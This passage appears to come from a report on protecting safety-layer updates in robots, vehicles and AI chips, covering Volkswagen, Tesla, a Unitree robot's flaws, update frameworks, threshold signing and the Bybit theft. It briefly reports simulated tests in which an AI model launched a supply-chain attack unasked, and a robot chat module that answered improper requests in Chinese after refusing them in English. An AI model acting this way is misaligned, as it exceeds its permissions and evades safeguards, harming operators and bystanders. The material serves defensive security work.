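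Engineers call this route a supply-chain attack because the attacker reaches the customer through a supplier. AI agents are becoming a new source of such attacks. In simulated tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026, an AI model sometimes carried one out without being asked to.

### The maker itself: Volkswagen's 2014 recall

A maker has the key, the release process and its customers' trust. Volkswagen used all three to improve a fraud.

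The company had sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test. During a test the software ran the emissions controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The emissions controls enforced a legal limit that protects people's health, but they were not an independent safety layer, because the same engine computer ran both the controls and the cheat.

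Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, and its agreed statement of facts with the US Department of Justice confirms that a software update refined its emissions-test cheat. From about 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra strain on the hardware. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test. To recognise tests more reliably, they had the software monitor the steering wheel, which hardly moves while a car runs on a test stand's rollers.

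In 2014 Volkswagen installed the new software in cars that were already on the road. It told American regulators and customers that the update would make improvements, and concealed that it would switch the emissions controls off sooner. Some cars had been driving with full emissions controls by accident, and the update stopped this, so it was a weakening update under the definition in the previous section.

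In the spring of 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published results from diesel cars they had driven on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Two Volkswagens had far exceeded the emissions limit. Volkswagen offered a recall to fix the problem. California's Air Resources Board then tested repaired cars, found that their emissions were still too high, and pressed the company for an explanation until, in September 2015, it admitted cheating.

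The extra pollution from the update is hard to separate from the pollution caused by the original cheat, which had been in use since the 2009 models. Official tests followed a laboratory procedure that the software could recognise, and nobody outside the company and its suppliers compared the old software with the new. Volkswagen also took advantage of the word "recall", which leads owners and officials to expect a repair.

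### The maker itself: Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla openly loosened a rule in Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. In October 2020 it began sending selected customers a test version with a function that let the car roll through all-way stops, where every road entering the crossing has a stop sign, without coming to a halt.

According to Tesla's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, the car could cross an intersection at 0.1 to 5.6 mph (up to 9 km/h) only if several conditions were met. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be travelling at less than 5.6 mph. Its sensors had to have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road entering the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less.

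These conditions amount to an argument that the newly permitted states were harmless. The argument depends on the car's sensors, because if they miss a cyclist, the software treats the road as clear of cyclists. A full stop, which the law requires, gives the driver and the software more time to notice such a mistake.

After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles. It filed the report on 27 January, and the recall became public on 1 February. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the function. It removed the function with an over-the-air update, the same channel that had spread the weaker rule, so the withdrawal was quick and owners did not have to visit a workshop.

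Tesla released the function without the safeguard of outside approval, which it did not need because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The function remained available for more than a year. It was part of the driving software. A separate layer that checked this software against a simple rule, such as never crossing a stop line before the wheels have stopped, would have blocked the new behaviour until somebody changed that rule as well.

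Volkswagen and Tesla made their changes deliberately, but a maker can also cause damage by accident, as the security company CrowdStrike did with a faulty update in July 2024. A company that runs a chatbot can loosen the chatbot's rules just by editing its prompt.

### A robot dog with open firmware

An outsider can attack some robots on sale today with much less skill than the makers of TRITON had. *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, a December 2025 study, describes ten vulnerabilities in the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that universities, companies and hobbyists use for research, teaching and inspection.

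The researchers recorded the robot's Bluetooth and network traffic, took apart the phone app that controls it, and sent altered requests to the manufacturer's cloud service. They also tested the chat module in two languages and examined the hardware ports.

Five of the weaknesses concern the way the robot connects to phones and networks:

- Every robot and every copy of the app uses the same built-in encryption key.
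- Anyone who has that key can imitate the app's opening message to the robot.
- The same key is all that protects the owner's Wi-Fi password during set-up.
- The app accepts any server that claims to be the manufacturer's.
- The robot allows remote login with a trivial factory-set password. (One summary in the paper lists an outdated form of Wi-Fi encryption here instead.)

Four more flaws are in the core software and the cloud. The chat module rejected improper requests in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese. Other apps on the owner's phone could send movement commands through the official app. A stranger could register an unclaimed robot as their own or cancel an existing owner's registration.

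The tenth weakness is in the firmware, which anyone who connects a cable to the robot's USB port can copy in full, along with the rest of its software, without a password. According to the paper, the port also accepts altered software, and the robot has no secure boot to reject it. The published demonstration shows only the copying, so the claim about overwriting rests on the paper's description. If the claim is correct, anyone with a cable and a few minutes alone with the robot could install altered software on it.

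An attacker may not need physical access, because the factory-set login works from any device on the same local network and gives full control of the robot's operating system. The researchers write that someone who logs in this way could change the control programs, disable safety subsystems or replace the firmware.

The researchers tested these weaknesses on their own equipment and describe no injuries or attacks on other people's robots. They regard the Go2 as typical of its field, but tests of one product can't establish that. For the firmware, they recommend secure boot, proof of authorisation before anyone can write new software to the device, locked debugging ports, and rollback protection, which stops a device from installing an older version even if the maker validly signed it. Without this protection, an attacker could reinstall a genuine old version whose flaws are public.

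### What would a signature check have stopped?

| Case | Would a working signature check have stopped it? | What would have got past the check |
|---|---|---|
| TRITON | Only if the attackers could not use the signing key | The change to the firmware in working memory |
| Poland | Yes, the malicious firmware | Logins with default accounts |
| SolarWinds | No | The whole update, which SolarWinds had signed |
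| Havex | Only if the attackers added the malware after the maker had signed | Malware added before signing |
| Volkswagen | No | The whole update |
| Tesla | No | The whole update |
| Unitree Go2 | Yes, firmware altered through the USB port | Forged movement commands; changes to files that the signature does not cover |

Later versions of the Triconex controllers that TRITON targeted can verify signatures on the programs engineers load, but CISA warns that this is not a complete defence. The signing credentials are stored on the programming workstation, which the TRITON attackers had to take over anyway. From there, they could have signed their own program. If the key had been stored elsewhere, for example on a device that an engineer has to plug in and unlock for each change, the controller would have refused the attackers' program.

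Secure boot would not have detected TRITON, because TRITON did not change the stored firmware. The added code existed only in working memory, so a full restart would have erased it. But a safety controller is meant to run without interruption, so the code could have remained for months. Detecting it would have required a check on the running firmware that the attackers could not disable.

In Poland and on the Go2, a signature check would have blocked the malicious firmware itself. Of the cases here, these devices were also the easiest to alter. Signatures work against outsiders who have only access to the device. An attacker who faces a working check has to target the signing key or the people who use it, as the intruders at SolarWinds did.

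In the Volkswagen and Tesla cases, the company that weakened the rule also held the signing key the car accepts. Requiring a second signature from a regulator would have helped only if the regulator had examined what the software did. Volkswagen had given officials a false account of its update, and an official who relied on that account would probably have signed.

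## What must a device check before it installs an update?

A valid signature proves that a keyholder approved an update, but not that the update is the newest one or that the maker meant it for this device. An attacker without the key can therefore do harm by sending a signed update that is old or made for a different machine, or two signed updates that nobody has run together. To refuse these, the device must also check the version number, the expiry date, whether the update is meant for that device, and a signed list of the components that belong together. These checks ensure that the device runs what its update authority currently wants, even if that includes a bad rule.

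### Attacks with genuine files

In a rollback attack, the attacker gets a device to install an older version. Suppose version 5 of the robot arm's settings contained too small a margin C, and version 6 corrected it. The signature on version 5 is still valid, so anyone who kept a copy can send it to the arm. To stop this, the arm stores the highest version number it has accepted and refuses anything lower. The version number has to be part of the signed data, or the attacker could give the old file a higher number.

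Checking version numbers doesn't help if news of version 6 never reaches the arm. An attacker who controls the network connection can keep answering that version 5 is the latest, which engineers call a freeze attack. The defence is a signed, short-lived statement of what is current, so that a device that can't get a fresh one can raise an alarm. In a table that Thomson Reuters (2026) generated for one of its software repositories on 9 June, this statement expired on 16 June, while the list of approved files was valid until June 2027. An attacker on the network could therefore have hidden a new release for about a week.

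Expiry dates need a trustworthy clock, because setting the clock back makes an expired statement valid again. The Update Framework, a widely used design for secure updates, lets whoever builds the update system decide what a machine should do when the date passes. For a safety layer, the sensible choice is to keep enforcing the current rules and alert somebody. If the layer switched itself off, an attacker would gain as much as from a malicious update. Stopping the robot arm isn't a good alternative, because anyone who could cut its network cable could then halt the plant.

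A correctly signed update can also reach a machine it wasn't made for. Suppose the arm's manufacturer also sells a smaller model that stops in 0.2 s and 0.1 m. With the same reaction time and margin, its protective distance is 0.78 m. If the larger arm accepts the smaller arm's settings, it starts braking at 0.78 m instead of 1.2 m, even though the signature is valid and the version may be the newest. The signed data should therefore name the hardware model, and also the serial number if the values were measured on one particular arm.

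A mix-and-match attack combines components that are each genuine and suitable for the machine but don't work together. The new scanner firmware from the first section, which takes 0.1 s longer to recognise people, requires a protective distance of 1.46 m. If an attacker lets the firmware through but blocks its matching settings, the arm brakes too late. A signed list with the version or hash of every component prevents this if the arm installs the whole set or none of it. The list shows only that the maker released the components together, so the maker still has to test each combination before signing it.

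### Why the signature must cover settings and calibration

These checks are useless if the arm then reads v_h from an unsigned file, but existing designs allow that file to be signed too. The Update Framework does not interpret the files it distributes, so it protects a text file with ten numbers the same way it protects a program. *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, lists changing configuration settings as one purpose of an update.

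Calibration is harder because the manufacturer cannot sign measurements that a technician has yet to make in the plant. Delegating signing authority solves most of this problem. In The Update Framework, the party that approves files can let someone else sign files with particular names, and can withdraw that permission by signing a new list. A robot manufacturer could let the integrator sign calibration and site settings but not firmware. A key with explicit permissions would then replace the technician's password.

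Requiring a signature for every change to the tool data would slow technicians down. A technician setting up a robot cell may change the data twenty times in a day, and could be tempted to bypass the signing step. One compromise would be to accept unsigned values only while the arm moves slowly under a technician's hand-held enabling switch, and to require a signature before the arm runs automatically.

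### The Update Framework: four roles with separate keys

Work on The Update Framework began in 2009, after two researchers found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux. Because signing keys can be stolen, the framework divides the authority to sign among four roles so that one theft does limited damage.

| Role | What it signs | Where its key should be |
|---|---|---|
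| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of every approved file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline |
| Timestamp | The current version of the snapshot list | Online, because a program renews the signature automatically |

The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the timestamp list is separate from the snapshot list partly because devices download the timestamp list very often, so it has to be small. The separation also lets the snapshot key stay offline, which matters because an online key is easy to steal. Not everyone keeps the snapshot key offline, though. Thomson Reuters, for example, keeps both the timestamp and snapshot keys online.

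A device works through the lists in this order:

1. It starts with the root list that it received in the factory and fetches each later root list in turn, until there are no more.
2. It fetches the timestamp list and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date.
3. If there is something new, it fetches the snapshot list, compares it with the timestamp list, and makes sure that no targets list has gone back to an older version or disappeared.
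4. It fetches the targets list, and checks that its version is the one in the snapshot list and that the signature and expiry date are valid.
5. It downloads the file itself, up to the size given in the targets list, and compares the hash.

Each download has a size limit, because an attacker could otherwise send an endless file until the device's memory is full.

The root list needs the most care because it contains the keys for everything else. A new root list must be signed by enough keyholders from the old list and enough from the new one. If the old list requires two signatures and the new one requires three, at least two of the old keyholders and three of the new ones must sign. A robot arm that has been in storage for three years can then check each root list against the one before it, and trust only new keys that the previous keyholders have approved.

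Someone who steals only the timestamp key cannot install anything, but can keep presenting an old snapshot list as current until that list expires. A thief who also has the snapshot key can combine targets lists of different ages, as long as the device has not yet seen the newer ones. Installing arbitrary software also requires the targets key, or as many targets keys as the root list specifies. A thief with enough root keys can appoint new holders for every role. If that happens, The Update Framework advises owners to assume that attackers have already taken over the affected machines and to distribute a new root list by some other route, which for a robot arm probably means a visit from a technician.

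How well this protects a user depends on the configuration. At Thomson Reuters, each role needs only one signature and the same person signs for root and targets, so anyone who can sign as that person could replace all the keys. The framework allows several signatures per role, but it also allows a single key for the whole system, which is insecure according to its specification.

The Update Framework's design is well established. The framework graduated from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after open-source software for data centres, in December 2019. Its reference implementation is still actively maintained, and PyPI (2026), the public repository for Python packages, verified the origin of version 7.0.1 on 2 September. New specifications also build on the framework, such as *Tool release metadata* from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance.

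### Uptane: two repositories for a vehicle

A car contains up to 150 small computers, called electronic control units, and two cars of the same model may need different software. An automated service therefore has to decide which file each unit in each car gets. The service must keep its signing key online, where it is easier to steal than a key stored offline.

Uptane, an adaptation of The Update Framework for vehicles, uses two repositories, each with all four of the framework's roles. People control the image repository, which holds every approved file and changes rarely. The automated director repository receives a signed report of what is installed in a car, looks the car up in an inventory, and signs an instruction for that car. A unit that does full verification accepts a file only if both repositories have signed matching entries for it, with the same size and hash.

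An attacker who takes over the director can choose only among files that the image repository has approved. Two more fields narrow the choice. A hardware identifier stops a control unit from installing software meant for another model, and a release counter blocks older versions. The standard recommends both fields but does not require them. If a carmaker leaves them out, an attacker with the director's keys could send a brake unit an obsolete file. Even with both fields, the attacker can update some units and not others. An attacker who has only the image repository's keys can approve a malicious file, but the director will not tell any car to install it.

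Some control units are too slow or have too little memory for full verification. Uptane lets these units do partial verification, in which they check the time and the director's targets list but ignore the image repository. This gives up the main benefit of having two repositories. Uptane's deployment guide says that an attacker who has the director's targets key and can send messages to such a unit can make it install malicious software. The main unit that downloads updates for the others must always do full verification, but this offers little protection if the attacker has found another way into the car's internal network. Units that run a safety layer should do full verification themselves, and the manufacturer should fit a better processor if the current one is too weak.

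Uptane also deliberately excludes two routes of attack: an intruder in the maker's build system, as at SolarWinds, and programming through the diagnostic port, which workshops use all the time. According to Dafoe, Siy and colleagues, in *Hardware-assisted Runtime In-vehicle ECU Firmware Self-attestation and Self-repair*, the usual protocol authenticates only the diagnostic tool, and anyone who passes this test can typically write any code to any unit in the car. They add that attackers can usually pass it without a valid tool. A device that checks wireless updates in every way described here is therefore still vulnerable if it accepts anything through a cable.

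A working group published the first version of the Uptane standard in July 2019. According to Uptane, now a Linux Foundation project, the latest version is 2.1.0, released in June 2023.

### SUIT: one signed manifest for a small device

A scanner or a motor drive may have only a few tens of kilobytes of working memory, too little for eight signed lists from two repositories. For such devices the IETF developed SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things), which puts everything the device must check into one signed document, the manifest.

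The manifest contains a sequence number that must not decrease, identifiers for the manufacturer and device type, and the size and hash of each file. It also specifies where each file belongs in memory and how to install it, and can list other manifests it depends on. An expiry date is optional, so a device whose manufacturer omits it has no protection against a freeze attack. Because the manifest can describe several files, one signature can cover firmware, rules and settings together, which suits a safety layer well. Researchers have also proposed adding formal guarantees about what the software does.

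The IETF published the architecture in 2021 and the list of required contents in January 2022. The binary format was still a draft in 2025, but manufacturers had already begun building products on it.

SUIT doesn't prescribe separate roles. If a single key signs the manifests, whoever steals it can install anything. Manufacturers can give different keys power over different components, but they have to set this up themselves. The following table compares the thefts, assuming that every optional field is present and that each list contains the hash of the next:

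| Stolen keys | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| The Update Framework: timestamp | Hide new releases until the snapshot list expires |
| The Update Framework: timestamp and snapshot | Hide releases until the targets list expires; combine lists of different ages |
| The Update Framework: timestamp, snapshot and enough targets keys | Install any software |
| The Update Framework: enough root keys | Install any software and appoint new keyholders |
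| Uptane: all keys of the director | Choose among approved files; install any software on units with partial verification |
| Uptane: all keys of the image repository | Block updates |
| Uptane: all keys of both | Install any software |
| SUIT: the only signing key | Install any software |

### Errors in the code that does the checking

A well-designed update system can still fail because of errors in its code. A February 2026 entry in the Go Vulnerability Database reports that an implementation of The Update Framework in the Go programming language incorrectly validated the number of signatures required for delegated files. Until its developers fixed this, an integrator's files might not have had the protection the manufacturer had configured.

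Formal proofs can show whether an update design meets its requirements. *Towards a formal verification of secure vehicle software updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) analyses UniSUF, another design for vehicles, with ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for successful attacks. The paper sets out eight requirements, including that an adversary cannot return a car to an earlier version, that each update file works for only one designated vehicle, and that the procedure always ends. The design satisfies all eight in the paper's model. The proof covers only the model and its assumptions, so it does not rule out programming errors such as miscounting signatures.

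### When a failed update needs the old version back

Rollback protection can block the quickest fix for a faulty update. If version 8 crashes on start-up, a device that refuses all older versions cannot return to version 7. MITRE calls rollback protection optional and warns that it may complicate a device's processes, but for a safety layer it should be required. The conflict is largely a matter of timing, and a device that can store two versions can resolve it.

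Such a device has two storage slots. It runs from one and writes the update to the other, so that a working version is always present. It also keeps a counter, in memory that can only count upwards, with the lowest version number that it is still willing to start. Take an arm that runs version 7 from slot A, with the counter at 7:

1. The arm downloads version 8 into slot B and makes all the checks, while version 7 continues to work. The counter stays at 7.
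2. When the arm is standing still and nobody is near, it restarts from slot B. The start-up program records that version 8 is on trial.
3. Version 8 tests itself. It reads the scanner, applies the brakes and measures how long the arm takes to stop.
4. If the tests succeed, the arm marks slot B as good and only then raises the counter to 8. From now on it refuses version 7.
5. If version 8 crashes or fails a test, a timer restarts the arm from slot A. Version 7 starts, because the counter is still at 7.

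If the arm had raised the counter in step 1 and version 8 had then failed, the arm would have had no usable version, because it would have had to refuse version 7. If it never raised the counter, an attacker could reinstall version 7 at any time. Android phones similarly raise their stored number only after the new version has started successfully.

During the trial, an attacker can still force the arm back to version 7, for instance by repeatedly cutting the power until the start-up program stops trying the new version. This achieves no more than blocking the update would have, but the trial should be short, and the arm should report a failed trial.

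The maker may also learn of a defect in version 8 weeks later, when the counter already blocks version 7. It then renumbers the old code as version 9 and signs it again. This takes longer than switching slots, but it ensures that only the update authority, not an attacker, can decide to go back. The same applies to settings, and firmware and settings have to go back together, because old settings with new scanner firmware were the dangerous combination in the example above.

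Small control units may have room for only one version of their software, so an update has to overwrite the working copy. Uptane recommends that such a unit first store a backup of that copy elsewhere in the car. It also recommends waiting until conditions are safe, such as when the car is parked, before installing anything.

Counters that only go up allow fast-forward attacks, in which a thief with a signing key publishes a list with an enormous version number, making every later genuine list look like a rollback. The Update Framework lets devices recover by deleting the stored timestamp and snapshot lists and starting to count again when the root role replaces either role's key. A counter made of fuses, which a chip burns one by one, cannot be reset, so a device should refuse a file whose number is implausibly far ahead.

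These checks can be ineffective if a device saves update data before verifying it. GitHub's *tough timestamp metadata is cached when it fails snapshot rollback check* (2025) describes such an error in an Amazon Web Services client for The Update Framework. The client saved a new timestamp list before checking whether it referred to an outdated snapshot. It detected the rollback, but the rejected list was already in storage, and the client could then use it as the starting point for its next comparison.

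### Repairing damaged firmware

A failing memory chip or an intruder who writes to the firmware directly can also corrupt it between updates. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018), from the American standards institute NIST, calls for protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting any that still occur, and restoring a good version. The guidelines also cover the critical data a device needs to start and run correctly, and the settings of a safety layer are clearly such data.

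Dafoe and colleagues propose a way to check and repair firmware in a car that is being driven. Checking a signature over the entire firmware would take too long for a unit that has to react in real time, so a protected area of the processor checks a few randomly chosen blocks at regular intervals. When software overwrites a file in flash memory, the memory's controller writes the new data to fresh pages and marks the old ones as invalid, but doesn't erase them immediately. The proposed controller keeps those old pages, so it can restore the last good version of the firmware even while malware is running on the main processor.

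Random checks are good at finding large changes. If 1% of the blocks are altered, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one of them. But changing a single number can be enough to weaken a safety layer. If only one block in 10,000 is altered, the same 300 checks find it about 3% of the time. The settings file is short, so the unit can check all of it every time.

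The proposal also assumes that malware in working memory always leaves a trace in the stored firmware. TRITON left none, so a check of the flash memory would have missed it.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key stored in a device, for all the signature methods in common use today. No such computer exists yet, but an industrial robot may work for twenty years. If its public key is in memory that nobody can rewrite, anyone who obtains such a computer during that time could sign updates that every robot of that type would accept.

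In 2024, NIST published standards for two quantum-resistant signature methods, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. It had already approved two others, LMS and XMSS, in 2020. These rely only on hash functions and suit firmware well because it needs few signatures. But each signature uses up a one-time key, and reusing a key can let an attacker forge signatures, so the maker needs a reliable record of which keys have been used. Even restoring the signing computer from a backup can cause a key to be reused. The US National Security Agency wants its suppliers to sign firmware exclusively with quantum-resistant methods by 2030.

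ML-DSA signatures are much larger than those made with Ed25519, a common method today. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. Romansky, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2025), in *State Machine Model for The Update Framework (TUF)*, point out that the overhead adds up in a design with four roles, because each device has to receive and check several signatures for one update. With one signature per list, four lists need 256 bytes of signatures with Ed25519 and 9,680 with ML-DSA. Full verification in Uptane doubles both figures. A SUIT manifest with one ML-DSA signature needs only 2,420 bytes for the signature, which is an advantage for a small scanner.

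Devices already in use can switch to the new signing method in two steps, if their memory allows it. The maker first sends an update, signed with the old method, that lets the device verify signatures made with the new one, and then replaces the keys. The first program that runs in secure boot usually cannot be changed, so new machines should be built with a resistant method in it.

### A market for robot skills

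Robots are starting to receive software from more than one maker. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, describe markets where robot owners install new skills much as phone owners install apps. They argue that a central signing authority suits these markets poorly because hospitals and warehouses answer to different regulators, many sites have no internet connection, and one or two engineers may look after dozens of robots.

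In one system, each site keeps a folder with the public keys of the publishers it trusts. An engineer adds a key to trust a publisher and deletes it to withdraw that trust. The shared server that distributes the skills checks nothing, so each site decides for itself which packages to accept. When three test sites with different sets of trusted keys received the same five packages, two sites accepted four each, though not the same four, and the third accepted one.

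The team then attacked the system 5,000 times, in five series of 1,000. In its strict mode, the system refused every package from an unknown publisher, every altered package, every package with a forged signature and every package from a publisher whose key the site had deleted. These perfect scores are unsurprising, because they follow almost directly from how signatures and a list of keys work. With a minimum version set, the system refused 966 of 1,000 old versions. The other 34 got through because of stray spaces or suffixes in the version number, which a plain integer would have avoided. Without a minimum version, which is the default, the system refused no old versions.

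The format leaves other gaps. The signature covers the package but not the accompanying file that records the signing date, so anyone can change the date. That file also has no expiry date or device identity. Outside strict mode, an unsigned package installs after a warning, so an attacker could presumably alter a package, delete its signature and still get it installed.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some protection for simplicity, and they consider this trade-off right for robots. It may well be right for a skill such as folding towels, on a robot with an independent safety layer, but it is wrong for the safety layer itself. They measured a package's signature file and one trusted key at 511 bytes, against 5,151 for the lists of The Update Framework, so there is room to add the missing version number, expiry date and serial number. Withdrawing a stolen key would still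 be the slowest step, because an engineer has to delete it at every site.

The team also considered two real attacks, SolarWinds and the 2024 back door in XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems include. In the XZ case, somebody spent about two years making useful contributions, became a trusted maintainer, and then released a version with hidden malicious code. A device that made every check in this section would have installed that version, because it was the newest, was meant for the machines that received it, and was signed by a person entitled to sign.

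## Who should have to approve a change to the safety rules?

A device that performs every check in the previous section can still install a harmful update if someone entitled to sign it does so. If one person with one key can approve an update, an attacker only has to rob, bribe or deceive that person. The signer can also be the attacker, as with XZ Utils, where a maintainer hid malicious code and could release it without anyone else's signature. And if the only key is destroyed in a fire, nobody can sign a repair for the device any more.

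Threshold approval removes this single point of failure. Under a k-of-n rule, a device accepts an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. This stops a lone thief or insider. It can also delay an urgent repair, and if all the signers rely on the same software, it protects much less than one would expect from the number of signatures required.

### How a device counts approvals

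The acceptance program for AI chips that Petrie and Aarne give, mentioned earlier, applies such a rule. It comes from the second part of a three-part report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposal to seal each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure together with a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor stores the number k and a list of authorised signers with their public keys. When an update arrives, the processor works through the attached signatures:

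1. It computes the hash of the update.
2. It takes a signature and skips it if the signer's name is not on the list.
3. It also skips the signature if it has already counted a valid one from the same signer.
4. It checks the signature against the hash with that signer's public key, and counts it if it is valid.
5. It accepts the update as soon as it has counted k signers, and refuses it if the signatures run out first.

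The third step keeps one party from signing three times. But the program compares names, not keys, so if somebody enters the same key under two names, its holder gets two votes. Every signature must also match the same hash, so if five parties approve five slightly different files, no file has enough signatures. The program does not check the version number or the type of device, so other code has to.

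### The price of each extra signature

Suppose thieves steal each of five keys with a probability of 5% in a year, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule they need at least three keys, and the probability that they get them is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three keys out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. The result is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key.

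Every extra signature also makes it harder to get an update approved at all. If each signer is reachable on a given day with a probability of 90%, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Thieves get enough keys in a year | Enough signers are reachable in a day |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 90% |
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
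| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

A 3-of-5 rule is better than a single key in both respects. A 5-of-5 rule is extremely hard to defeat by theft, but it would leave a dangerous defect unrepaired on four days out of ten. It also fails completely if one keyholder loses a key, because the update that would replace the lost key needs that key's signature. To block updates under a k-of-n rule, an attacker has to disable n − k + 1 keys, which is three under a 3-of-5 rule but only one under a 5-of-5 rule.

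These figures are for one year, and stolen keys accumulate. If nobody replaces the keys for ten years, each has a 40% chance of being stolen by then, and the chance that thieves have at least three is 32%. If the keyholders replace all five keys every year, a thief with two old keys has to start again, and the risk over the ten years falls to 1.2%. For a robot arm that works for twenty years, regular replacement therefore matters more than the choice between three signatures and four.

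### When five signers are really one

All these results assume that the thefts are independent. Suppose the five signers view and sign updates with the same program, and attackers have a 1% chance per year of taking over that program, which would let them get all five signatures at once. The total risk under a 3-of-5 rule then rises from 0.12% to 1.1%, and requiring all five signatures would only reduce it to 1%.

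Shared staff have the same effect. If one administrator looks after three of the five keys, anyone who gets that administrator's access has enough keys to approve a change. If the chance of this is 5%, the 3-of-5 rule is exactly as weak as a single key. Even if the administrator looks after only two of the keys, the risk is 0.7%, about six times the risk calculated for independent keys.

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion through such a shared weakness. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, call it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Bybit kept the money in a wallet controlled by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and every transaction needed three signatures. The signers prepared and approved transactions on a website run by another company, Safe. According to the Wilson Center's *The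 Bybit Heist*, attackers tricked one of Safe's developers, took over his workstation and used it to alter the website's code.

The altered website worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When one of them approved a transfer from this wallet, the code replaced the transaction just before the signing step, collected the signature, and then restored the original details. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but they were approving an instruction that changed the address of the program the wallet runs, so that it ran the attackers' program instead. BlockSec's *Bybit $1.5B Hack* (2025) describes the theft as a malicious upgrade of the wallet, and that upgrade had all the valid signatures it needed.

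The attackers stole none of the signers' keys. Bybit reported that its own systems were intact, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*. Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's server two minutes after the theft. The investigators still found it in stored browser files. The FBI attributes the attack to the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government.

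A separate device for storing keys can show its owner what it is about to sign. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an expert's view that the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on their devices. Those details would have been hard to check. When Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what such devices display, the genuine and false transactions differed mainly in long strings of characters and in one field that changed from 0 to 1. Bybit had also approved a similar-looking transaction in January. Rivas and colleagues recommend a simpler wallet that can only make the transfers Bybit needs, readable displays, and an internal service that compares each transaction with fixed policies.

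The same attack would work on a robot arm's settings. Three officials might see a file on the manufacturer's website that raises the margin C, while the file they sign lowers v_h to 0.4 m/s. If they all rely on the same display, an attacker who controls it can get all three signatures. To approve the change independently, each official has to compute the file's hash on their own computer and read the changed values with software that the others don't use.

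### Different thresholds for different changes

If every change needs the same number of signatures, the rule is too slow for small corrections or too lax for large ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for updates to the whole system and a smaller majority for changes to a settings file, as long as the new values stay within a specified range.

Somebody has to check that the range is safe with every setting at its worst end. Suppose two signatures are enough to move v_h between 1.5 and 1.7 m/s, T_s between 0.35 and 0.45 s, and C between 0.08 and 0.12 m. None of the three changes alone shortens the protective distance of 1.2 m by more than 8 cm. Together they reduce it to

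1.5 × (0.1 + 0.35) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.08 ≈ 1.06 m

The two signers could therefore bring the stopping line 14 cm closer without ever leaving the range.

An update can also change the approval rule itself. David Dalrymple (known as Davidad), who developed the original flexHEG concept, considers this essential. In his talk *flexHEG*, he asks for "a quorum to change the quorum", so that one government or a few could start the system and others could join later without new chips. Changing the approval rule needs the highest threshold of all. If two signatures are enough to edit the settings file, and that file lists the signers, two people can make themselves the only signers and then approve anything.

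### Expiring licences and the power to shut down

A signed update has no effect until somebody installs it, and an operator who profits from the old rules has a reason to delay. This matters little when chips only report which rules they run, because the report would show the old version. For cases where the rules have to bind the operator, Petrie and Aarne propose licences that expire and that specify a minimum software version number. The guarantee processor stops the chip if it has run too long without a new licence, or if its software is older than the licence allows.

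An operator can ignore an update until its current licence expires, which takes up to three months if licences last three months. Shorter licences shorten this delay but mean more work for operators. The processor doesn't need an internet connection, because a licence can arrive by any channel, including a data diode, a link that physically lets data in but not out. It does need a secure clock to tell when a licence has expired. It could count its own working cycles instead, but then an operator could leave a chip idle and save up permitted running time for later.

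Whoever issues the licences can stop every chip by issuing no more licences. In *Part III* of the same report, Aarne and Petrie (2025) try to limit this power. In their basic design, the approvers are major states or groups of states, and all of them have to sign every rule change. Each version of the rules expires after, for example, three months, but a majority of the approvers can extend the current one. Without such extensions, a single state could threaten to disable everyone's chips by refusing to sign a new version. The danger would be greatest if that state had already found a way around the rules on its own chips, because its refusal would then disable only the other states' chips.

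Extensions can also be abused. All the approvers might sign a stricter version while a few of them secretly extend the old one and keep using it in some of their data centres. If those few are enough to extend a version, the chips there cannot detect that a stricter one exists. Aarne and Petrie suggest signing devices that number everything they sign and cannot sign two versions for the same period, though they leave the details to further research. Without such devices the deception is hard to rule out, because proving that somebody did not sign a file would take evidence from every device that holds the key.

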